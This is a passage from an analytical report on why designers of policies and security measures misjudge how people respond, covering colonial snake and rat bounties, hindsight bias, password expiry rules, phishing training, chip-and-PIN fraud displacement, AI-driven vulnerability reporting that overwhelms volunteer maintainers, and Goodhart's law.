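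Do and colleagues describe a researcher who put a prototype language system online, not expecting many people to try it. The public entered more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter. Thinking for an hour beforehand might have saved the researcher some of that time.

A defender of the incentives view could reply that a company and its staff have different interests. The company loses customers when a feature fails, but the developer who built it may have earned a bonus for launching on time. This reply is plausible for a large firm but less convincing for a small team, or for a researcher whose name is on the prototype.

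The cash machines also count against the view. The companies that designed security equipment for banks concentrated on sophisticated technical attacks, such as breaking the codes, but Anderson found that most fraud came from simpler causes, including theft by staff, badly run procedures and errors in setting up the equipment. The designers had nothing to gain from guarding against the wrong threat, and did so largely because banks and governments kept their failures secret. After an air crash, by contrast, investigators publish what went wrong and flying instructors teach it to new pilots.

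## The view that the charge is exaggerated or judged in hindsight

Narrow models, engineering courses, equilibrium neglect and weak incentives would each explain why designers overlook how people respond, but sceptics think there is less to explain. They argue that people often claim an intervention has backfired without measuring anything, that the best-known failures are a biased sample, and that nobody could have predicted some of the effects designers are blamed for.

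### Hirschman on claims that reforms backfire

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that opponents of reform have used the same three arguments since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis is that a reform will bring about the opposite of its aim, the futility thesis is that it will change nothing important, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something an earlier reform achieved. Hirschman had already set out these arguments in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988).

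Perversity means an offset above 100%, and futility an offset of about 100%, so a critic can't consistently claim both about the same reform. (Jeopardy is about harm to a different goal, which the offset doesn't measure.)

Critics of England's Poor Laws said that helping the poor encouraged idleness and so created poverty. In 1834 Parliament made the workhouse the only form of help, with conditions harsh enough to deter people from applying. People rioted, and the experience discredited the argument for a long time. But in 1984 Charles Murray made nearly the same claim about American welfare in *Losing Ground*.

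Some claims that a reform has a perverse effect may be true, but Hirschman complains that people like them for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Such claims are simple and surprising, and they let the analyst feel cleverer than the reformers. One of his targets was Jay Forrester, an engineer who modelled societies on computers. Forrester wrote in 1971 that the human mind is badly suited to understanding social systems and that programmes sometimes achieve the reverse of what people want. The bathtub experiments suggest that he was partly right about the human mind, but people can misunderstand a programme that works well.

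Hirschman had investigated one such claim himself, about Law 200, a 1936 Colombian land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it did the reverse, because landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman reviewed the historical record and concluded that the law had achieved several useful things and that its critics had been unfair.

He thought that side effects usually reduce a benefit without wiping it out. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but he considered it quite unlikely that deaths would rise overall. He also expected policymakers to notice perverse effects and correct them, at least when they make similar decisions repeatedly. British banks rejected complaints about phantom withdrawals for years and learned little, so repetition probably helps only if somebody records the results.

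Hirschman gave no figures for how often interventions backfire, so his claim that they rarely do is also unmeasured. The measured offsets discussed later are better evidence. Even if he is right, he has answered only the most extreme version of the charge, because designers can still get a forecast badly wrong when nothing backfires, as with the hypothetical safety device.

### Cobras in Delhi and rats in Hanoi

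Probably the most popular story about a backfiring intervention concerns cobras in Delhi. *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (Lucas and Fuller, 2018) gives the usual version. India's British rulers offered a bounty for cobras, and residents began breeding them for the money. When the government cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert named this the "cobra effect" in 2001.

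Nobody seems to have found a record of the cobra breeding. *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019) found nothing to suggest that it happened. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian conservation group Friends of Snakes Society, draws on a search of newspapers and government archives that found no breeding operation and no prosecution. The bounties it documents were in other places, including Madras, Bombay and Bengal.

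Madras began paying two annas per venomous snake in 1872. The number killed each month rose from 74 in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later. After spending £15,728, the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but the writer doubted it because the wild land was so extensive that people could catch as many snakes as they liked.

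In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against raising its rewards for snakes because this would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no evidence. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied in *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887) that this was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people collecting snakes' eggs and keeping them until they hatched, a practice he wanted the government to encourage. His reply was an expert opinion, not based on an inspection.

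The rumour that snake charmers bred poisonous snakes for the rewards survived anyway. Hansard (1907), the record of debates in the British Parliament, includes a question from an MP who repeated it and wanted India to stop paying the rewards. The minister replied that they usually cost no more than £200 a year across the whole country.

A group that campaigns for snakes is not a neutral judge, and small-scale breeding could have gone unrecorded. The officials in Bombay were also predicting what a *higher* reward would do, so a lack of breeding at the old rate doesn't prove them wrong. Still, they expected a behavioural response, were very confident about it, and don't seem to have checked for a decade, which is almost the opposite of the charge that designers underweight such responses.

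The rat bounty in Hanoi is much better documented. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini interviews the historian Michael Vann, who found about a hundred forms in a French archive with counts of rats killed between April and July 1902. French officials, afraid of plague, paid a few cents for each rat tail. The count rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000. After three months, officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Others were smuggling in rodents from the surrounding region.

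People in Hanoi did cheat the scheme. It is less clear whether the city ended up with more rats, because the forms covered only rats that people reported as killed.

Hanoi's officials could probably have foreseen some of this. Twenty-five years earlier, officials in Bombay had expected people to breed animals for a bounty, although nothing suggests that anyone in Hanoi knew this. Paying for whole rats would have removed the reason to release them alive. But somebody would have had to handle thousands of possibly infected bodies every day, so paying for tails may have been a reasonable compromise.

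### Selection and hindsight

Even true stories mislead if people mostly collect failures. Suppose designers launch 1,000 interventions and 50 of them backfire. If writers describe half of the backfires but only 1% of the rest, they produce 25 stories about backfires and roughly 10 about the other interventions. More than 70% of the stories are then about backfires, although only 5% of the interventions backfired. Hirschman made the related point that people pay little attention to welcome side effects, because nobody has to fix them, and tend to ignore policies without side effects.

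People who study a famous failure know how it ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group didn't know how the event had ended. The other four groups each read an extra sentence that said which outcome had occurred, and for three of them the sentence was false.

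One set of results for the war, with 20 students in each group, looked like this:

| Outcome | Average probability if students knew no outcome | Average probability if they believed this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups of students. Reporting an outcome raised the probability students assigned to it in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts they considered important. Students who believed the British had won thought it mattered a lot that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered less.

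Learning from an outcome can be sensible, so this alone doesn't prove that the students made a mistake. Fischhoff told other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Knowing the outcome still added 9.2 points on average. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who hadn't known, it added 8.7. A critic who asks what a designer should have seen coming attempts much the same task.

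*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review article, reports that more than 800 papers feature the effect. But direct repeats of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other may be an earlier version of the same study, since both looked at symptoms of depression.

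A shift of 10 percentage points matters mostly in close cases. Suppose a designer reasonably puts the chance of a £1 million harm at 30%, and preventing it would cost £350,000. By Learned Hand's rule, the designer can skip the precaution because the expected harm is £300,000. A judge who knows that the harm occurred may think it looked 40% likely, calculate an expected harm of £400,000, and find the designer careless. If the precaution had cost £50,000, the designer would have been careless at either probability, so hindsight bias would be no defence.

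These experiments are better evidence about wrong forecasts than about omissions. Fischhoff gave every student a list of four outcomes, so even those who didn't know the ending saw it listed. Designers have to think of a response themselves before they can judge how likely it is. Critics may underestimate how hard that is by much more than 10 points.

### Effects that are hard to foresee

Some effects are hard to predict, no matter how carefully designers look for them. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

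Suppose a new product could cause any of 20 kinds of harm. Only one will occur, and nobody can tell which. Preventing each kind before launch costs £1 million, so preventing all of them costs £20 million. If the designer waits instead, the harm costs £3 million and a redesign costs £15 million, or £18 million in total. Waiting is cheaper, but the designer will look foolish afterwards because the one precaution that mattered would have cost only £1 million.

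Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct. If a more flexible design costs an extra £2 million but cuts the cost of the redesign to £5 million, the total falls to £10 million. A designer can therefore be at fault for making a product hard to change, even if nobody could have predicted what would go wrong.

Hirschman went further and argued that poor foresight can be useful. In "The Principle of the Hiding Hand" (1967), he suggested that people underestimate their own ability to solve problems. If they also saw every difficulty in advance, they would turn down many worthwhile projects, so it helps that they underestimate the difficulties too. One of his examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, which depended on local bamboo. The bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened, but the managers found other supplies.

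If this happened often, better forecasts might do more harm than good. In 2016, Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested the idea on 2,062 projects; Hirschman had studied 11. Hirschman's pattern, in which unexpectedly high benefits make up for unexpectedly high costs, fitted about 22% of the 2,062. The rest fitted what Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call the "malevolent hiding hand", where optimism hides both high costs and disappointing benefits. They blame the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects usually do.

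Critics such as Lavagnon Ika replied that Flyvbjerg had tested a simpler theory than Hirschman's, which covered how people solve problems as well as budgets. Flyvbjerg answered that the planning fallacy still explains the data better.

The test also doesn't show how many of the projects were mistakes. Suppose the backers of a dam expect it to cost £100 million and bring £200 million in benefits, but it costs £140 million and brings £180 million. The dam counts against Hirschman because both forecasts were too optimistic, yet it leaves a gain of £40 million. To show that ignorance helped, Hirschman would need evidence that the backers would have refused the dam if they had known the true figures. The data make it hard to defend optimism as a general policy, but they provide little evidence about social side effects in particular.

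### "Unintended" as an excuse

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that designers are blamed too little. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) describe a coffee shop conversation, a composite of several of their own. A man enthusiastic about "smart cities" explains how central control of traffic lights could clear a path for ambulances. A feminist scholar raises mass surveillance, hacking and the environmental impact of the sensors. She also asks what use a faster ambulance is if the patient then waits hours at the hospital. He replies, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences," and considers the matter closed.

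Designers can hardly claim that nobody foresaw a problem when someone has already described it to them. Parvin and Pollock argue that people now use "unintended consequences" for effects that they can predict but that fall outside their own speciality. They call this the "angel trick". The designer acts like an angel with authority over one small area and leaves everything else to policymakers or an ethics board. This looks modest, but it lets the designer avoid responsibility. They also say that designers seem willing to take credit for unplanned effects that turn out well.

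Parvin and Pollock draw on the political scientist Frank de Zwart, who argues that policymakers often know an action may do harm and go ahead anyway. Researchers who assume that the policymakers were unaware of the risk never ask why they accepted it.

This is a fair criticism of the word, but a composite conversation can't show how often designers use it as an excuse. The enthusiast may also be right to go ahead. She lists several different concerns without estimating how likely or serious each one is, and hospital waiting times limit the traffic system's benefits but are not an effect of it. Parvin and Pollock reasonably object that she doesn't try to decide how much weight her warnings deserve.

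### Records of what designers could have known

Sceptics think that critics overestimate what designers could have known at the time, while Parvin and Pollock think that designers understate it. To settle a case, both sides need records from before the launch:

| Record | What a researcher could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Forecasts and lists of risks | Whether designers considered the response, and how large they expected it to be |
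| Minutes and budgets | Whether they rejected a precaution, and what it would have cost |
| Warnings from staff, users or outsiders | Whether anyone had told them |
| Research published by that date | Whether they could have found out |

Researchers should also count the warnings that didn't come true. If a team received 50 equally plausible warnings and one proved correct, ignoring that one looks much less careless than if it had been the only warning. Bombay's officials heard for years that people were breeding snakes.

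Researchers could also put other people in the designer's position, as Fischhoff did with the students who weren't told the outcome. They could give the original documents to 40 people in the same line of work and ask them to list likely responses, with a probability for each. If 30 of them mention the response that occurred, the designer did worse than most colleagues would have. If only one does, critics would have to show that published research had already described that response. The cases would have to be obscure and fairly recent, because people today may know the result or have learned from similar cases.

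To avoid studying only failures, researchers would need these records for everything an organisation launched in a given period, including forgotten projects. Many organisations won't have them. A missing record is also hard to interpret, because the team may never have thought about users, or its lawyers may have advised against writing about them. Password rules are easier to judge, because researchers published warnings about them long before the official advice changed.

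## Security rules and the people who must follow them

For decades, many employers made staff choose a new password every month or quarter. In 1999 researchers described how people got round this rule, and in 2010 researchers measured the effect, but official US advice didn't change until 2017.

### Changing passwords on a schedule

The rule that people must change their passwords regularly was originally based on how long it took to guess one. Computers store passwords in scrambled form, so a thief who copies the password file has to guess a password, scramble the guess and see whether it matches. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018) explains that this would have taken several months when organisations first proposed the rule, so a monthly change looked like a reasonable defence.

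If there are *S* possible passwords, the thief makes *R* guesses per second and each password lasts *L* seconds, the chance of finding a password before it expires is:

P = R × L ÷ S

Eight lower-case letters allow about 209 billion passwords. At a hypothetical 10,000 guesses per second, a thief needs eight months to try them all. If passwords expire after 30 days, the thief has only a 12% chance of finding one before it expires.

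Faster computers made this defence ineffective. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the current speed at many billions of guesses per second. At 10 billion, the same search takes 21 seconds.

The rule was also meant to lock out an intruder who had learned someone's password without the owner noticing. This works however fast computers are, but only if the intruder can't work out the new password from the old one. The formula leaves out this condition because it treats each new password as unrelated to the old one.

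In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published a study based on 139 questionnaires and 30 long interviews. Half of the respondents linked their passwords through some common element, and many people satisfied password rules with a series such as name1, name2, name3. A security manager who read the study knew roughly how staff would respond to such rules, but not how much the linked passwords would help an intruder. Passwords based on the names of different relatives are also linked, for example, but they are much harder to guess than a numbered series.

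In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) measured how much forced password changes help. They had the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university, where nobody could reuse a password within a year. Their program took an old password and applied small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", capitalising a letter or moving a block of digits to the front. It learned from other accounts which changes to try first.

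An attacker with a copy of the scrambled new password could work it out for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each. An attacker who had to type guesses into the login page could get into 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. Among accounts whose owners had made such small changes before, the first kind of attack worked on 63%.

If every new password had been unrelated to the old one, the intruder would have lost access to nearly all the accounts. But people based some new passwords on their old ones, which cancelled about 41% of the direct effect of changing passwords against one kind of attacker and 17% against the other. A better guessing program would raise both figures. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues had to crack the passwords before they could study them, so their sample may leave out the strongest ones.

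Even at an offset of 41%, the rule locked the intruder out of most accounts, so it might have been worth keeping if it had put no burden on users. But Habib and colleagues cite a NIST survey of 4,573 staff at the US Department of Commerce, who had nine work passwords on average. NIST estimated that these staff spent 12.4 hours a year changing passwords on a 90-day schedule, or about 20 minutes per change.

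Habib and colleagues found little evidence for some critics' further claim that forced changes make passwords worse because tired users pick simpler ones or reuse a password from another account. The 356 people who answered questions about their main workplace password commonly added digits to the old one, so the new one was probably no stronger, but they didn't report choosing weaker passwords or reusing them more. More frequent changes didn't lock more people out either. The rule seems to have wasted a lot of effort without backfiring, though the answers are self-reported, and someone who adds a "2" may not consider the result weak.

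In 2017 NIST advised that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes and should require a change only after something like a known breach. Its 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not". NIST's standards bind only US government systems, and the payment card industry's security standard still recommended regular changes in 2018.

The original calculation left out users' response. That omission explains less after 1999, when anyone who looked could have read about name1 and name2, although a manager might still have thought the problem was small. After 2010, it is more likely that managers knew about the response and gave it too little weight. A manager who dropped the rule might be blamed for the next break-in, while no security budget recorded the hours that staff lost. Users didn't push back much either. In Habib and colleagues' survey, 82% agreed that expiry made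 an unauthorised login less likely, and Habib and colleagues think people believed the advice because they had heard it so often.

### What a minute of users' time costs

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users who ignore security advice, whom security staff often describe as lazy, are behaving rationally, because following the advice would burden them more than the attacks do. The person who writes the advice doesn't bear that burden, so it is an externality.

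Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim spends 10 hours recovering. That averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that each user needs more than a second a day to follow therefore takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

Herley made a similar calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. About 180 million American adults were online, and Herley valued their time at twice the minimum wage, so one hour from each was worth $2.6 billion. If they all spent a minute a day checking web addresses, each would spend about six hours a year on it, and their combined time would be worth roughly $16 billion. Herley estimated that this was more than a hundred times what phishing cost them.

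By the same reasoning, if the Department of Commerce's password changes had prevented a break-in for one employee in 100 each year, the changes would have been worthwhile only if each break-in would have wasted at least 1,240 hours of work. A serious break-in might waste that much, but a typical one probably wouldn't.

Herley's argument has two problems. Losses may be low partly because many people already take precautions, so the right comparison is with the losses that would occur if they stopped. And an employee's mistake can hurt other people far more than it hurts the employee. If a hospital clerk opens a malicious link, it may take the clerk an afternoon to recover, but thousands of patients may lose their privacy. Herley gives a good reason to expect users to ignore advice, but it doesn't follow that everyone is better off when they do.

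Designers can add up the seconds a rule will take before they issue it, since this requires no research on human behaviour. Anyone who writes a ten-step security policy must know that the steps take time, so the mistake is usually to treat that time as if it had no value.

### Phishing training at a hospital

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The designers of this training must have considered how people behave, because the lesson is meant to change that, but they could still be wrong about whether anyone would read it.

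In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months and ten simulated phishing campaigns. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked got a lesson. Depending on the group, it was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the particular email. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

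Trained employees clicked on simulated phishing emails about 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others about 30%. An employer that sends a persuasive email in January and a clumsy one in June will record a big improvement even if nobody has learned anything. This is probably one reason organisations without a control group believe their training works.

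The training mostly failed to reach people. In a typical campaign only about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson. Avoiding one email didn't mean staff would avoid the next, since more than half clicked at least once during the study. Over half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users who saw a lesson completed it, so only about 2 in 100 employees finished one in a typical campaign.

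People who completed the interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click on a later email. This may be because the exercises work, or because careful people are more likely to finish them. People who completed more of the static lessons tended to click more. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently someone had taken the annual security course and whether they clicked.

Earlier laboratory studies had given better results. Volunteers in those studies played office workers, and they presumably paid attention because they had come for the lesson. Herley's argument would predict that a nurse in the middle of a shift, with other things to do, would close the page after ten seconds. The designers had thought about users but based their forecasts on people in a very different situation.

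This wrong forecast has lasted partly because organisations have reasons to train staff that don't depend on results. Regulations and insurance guidelines encourage training, and the US health department recommends monthly fake phishing campaigns for larger healthcare organisations. Before Ho and colleagues reported a problem, a trial by Lain and others, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, had found that trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. An employer that knows about both trials and doesn't change its training is discounting the evidence.

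### Chip cards and online fraud

Attackers also respond to security measures, and they have a stronger motive than users to get round them. Britain's banks replaced signatures with chip and PIN in the mid-2000s. The chip is hard to copy, and a thief needs the PIN to use a stolen card in a shop. But neither protects a customer who types the card number into a website.

According to APACS, then the trade body for British payments, losses from lost and stolen cards fell from about £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses on internet, phone and mail-order purchases rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Criminals also copied the magnetic stripe, which British cards still carried, and used the copies in countries that hadn't adopted chips.

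Online shopping was growing quickly, so online fraud would have grown even without chips, and not all of the £177 million rise can be counted as displaced fraud. Shop fraud, meanwhile, might have risen if the banks had kept signatures. To calculate the offset, one would need to know how much of each type of fraud there would have been without the chip.

Card companies knew that online payments were a weak point. Visa introduced an extra password for them in 2001, before most British customers had a chip and PIN card. So the banks probably expected fraudsters to move online. They may have underestimated the shift, or accepted it because online shops usually bore the loss from fraudulent payments. They may even have been right to introduce chip and PIN, since leaving physical shops unprotected would not have made websites safer.

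### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

AI models have recently become very good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to one of its strongest models to find such flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports the flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

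*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security company VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger at the start of November. Maintainers had received reports of 4,866 flaws that were still open, and only 217 others were marked "fixed". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes.

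VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, and its figure understates the number of repairs. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the same date:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (including 3,225 without outside review) | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

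*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains the difference between the two counts. The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 include only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. By Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than 4,400 reports remain without a patch, and the backlog grows whenever new reports arrive faster than patches, like the water in the bathtub experiments.

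Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. In the 24 October 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, he wrote that curl was receiving about ten new reports a day from many different people. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes the key maintainers as overloaded and announces that curl will handle all but the most serious reports in public. More people can then help assess them, but attackers can read them too. A tool meant to make software safer thus contributed to the volume of reports that led curl to give up some secrecy.

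The reports have some value. Anthropic had found a serious flaw in curl, so Stenberg signed up for its scanning service, which sent 45 findings. According to *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, the project had confirmed five of them as security flaws by then, and almost all the rest were ordinary bugs.

Anthropic foresaw the strain on maintainers. In its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it promises to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb". In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* said that security was now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 (14%). It expected many more patches soon, partly because most deadlines had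 not yet passed. Many more arrived, but so did many more reports, and the share patched in November was no higher, though that figure covers flaws of every severity.

Companies that fix their own code have done much better. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They have paid staff and don't need to wait for a volunteer to read a report, so the main shortage seems to be maintainers' time.

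Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) has since cut the time maintainers get before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company argues that other people's AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less time than it used to. It acknowledges that shorter deadlines "may put more pressure on software maintainers".

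Whether a shorter disclosure deadline helps depends on how maintainers respond. Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a month and receives 25 serious ones at once. It can fix them all within a 90-day deadline, but with 30 days it fixes only 10, and attackers can read about the other 15 while users are still exposed. The shorter deadline is better only if it makes the project work much faster, or if attackers would have found most of those 15 flaws anyway. So far VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, although attackers may have used others undetected.

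In practice the policy is gentler than this example. Anthropic may allow another 14 days when a maintainer is making progress, and it tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. It also supplies a suggested patch where it can. But checking a patch takes time as well. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two AI models to repair six complicated flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without also changing how the program behaved. (The tests used models from around the middle of 2026, and newer ones may do better.)

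Anthropic considered the burden on maintainers but decided that the risk from attackers mattered more. Critics could argue that it gave maintainers too little weight, and records from 2027 should help settle this. If attackers often exploit flaws that Anthropic published before a patch was ready, and seldom exploit the ones it kept private, the disclosure deadline was too short.

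## Measures that stop working when they become targets

Security managers could have predicted the effect of password rules better if they had known more about how staff choose passwords. More knowledge helps less when people's behaviour depends on the rule itself. A relationship that held while nobody acted on it may change once a government or company starts to use it, and predictions from a model that fits the old data perfectly will then be wrong. This is a particular danger with proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the outcome that matters, such as test scores used to measure learning.

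### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s, when central banks were setting targets for the money supply because it had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line. He had expected some relationships to weaken after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures central banks had chosen as targets. The governor of Canada's central bank reputedly said that the bank gave up its monetary targets because they had stopped working.

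A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes a comparison of several developed economies that supports Goodhart. In each country, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted measures did. A country's measures were all exposed to the same economic shocks, so this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although central banks didn't choose their targets at random.

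The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is a later paraphrase, usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated a harsher law in the same decade, which holds that relying on a number to make decisions makes it less accurate and also harms the activity it measures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

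In one of Campbell's examples, a target corrupted both the measure and the work being measured. Some American police departments were pressed to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. The clearance rate rose, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the best deals. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had far more safeguards. For decades hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything, so nobody had much reason to falsify it. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

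Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models have roughly this form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

Here θ (theta) is a set of fixed numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people behave, such as how much of any extra income they spend. Lucas objected that people choose this behaviour partly based on the policy they expect. If the government changes the rule it follows, θ changes too, and a simulation that uses the old θ misses that change.

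In Lucas's model of inflation, for example, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for extra demand for their own product. Suppose output rises by 0.5% for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and everyone expects 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend, so higher inflation appears to raise output reliably. A government relying on this pattern would expect permanent 6% inflation to keep output 2% above trend, but the gain disappears once everyone expects 6%.

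People may also respond more than the old model predicts. Earlier researchers estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that companies would treat it as permanent. But a company that expects the credit to last only about a year, and not to return for five years, has a strong reason to invest before it ends. By Lucas's rough calculation, the effect on investment is then about 4.5 times as large, or somewhat less if companies take time to adjust.

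Lucas insisted that this problem would remain even with a perfect estimate of θ, because the estimate describes only how people behaved under the old policy. In the formula at the start of this report, db/dx is the behavioural response. A designer can measure it accurately under one rule and find that it is different under the next. A model can forecast well for years, as long as policy follows the same pattern, and still be useless for choosing a new policy.

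A different kind of model could help, one that works out people's behaviour from what they want and expect. Lucas thought this was feasible when a government announces a clear rule that people understand, because an outsider can then tell what they expect. He thought no conceivable model could forecast the response to improvised, unannounced decisions.

Goodhart's law is about using a statistic for control, and Campbell's is about people who have a stake in a number. Lucas's argument applies even when there is no target and nobody is dishonest, since firms that learn to expect inflation aren't cheating anyone. An auditor can look for false confessions to burglary, but will find no misconduct when people have only adjusted their plans.

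### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people lump together as Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one.

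Suppose each candidate's score is their true value plus independent random noise, and both have a mean of zero and follow normal distributions. The expected true value of a candidate with score *s* is:

E(true value | *s*) = *s* × (variance of true value) ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. On average, the other two points are luck. Nobody has cheated, and the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, but not as good as the score suggests.

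*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest kind to beat, because the formula gives the correction. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking. But suppose another candidate scored 3 on a longer test with a quarter of the noise variance. That candidate's expected true value is 3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4, compared with 2 for the candidate who scored 4, so they are the better choice.

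The correction works only if the noise has roughly the shape the designer assumed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that normally distributed errors do little harm, but that if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with lower true values. As an invented example, suppose 99% of scores have the same noise as before, but in the other 1% the noise has ten times the standard deviation, perhaps because of data entry mistakes:

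| Score | Expected true value, ordinary noise only | Expected true value, 1% of scores very noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary noise almost never produces a score of 8, so a candidate who scores 8 is nearly always one of the mistakes. An employer would do much better hiring somebody who scored 4 than picking the highest score.

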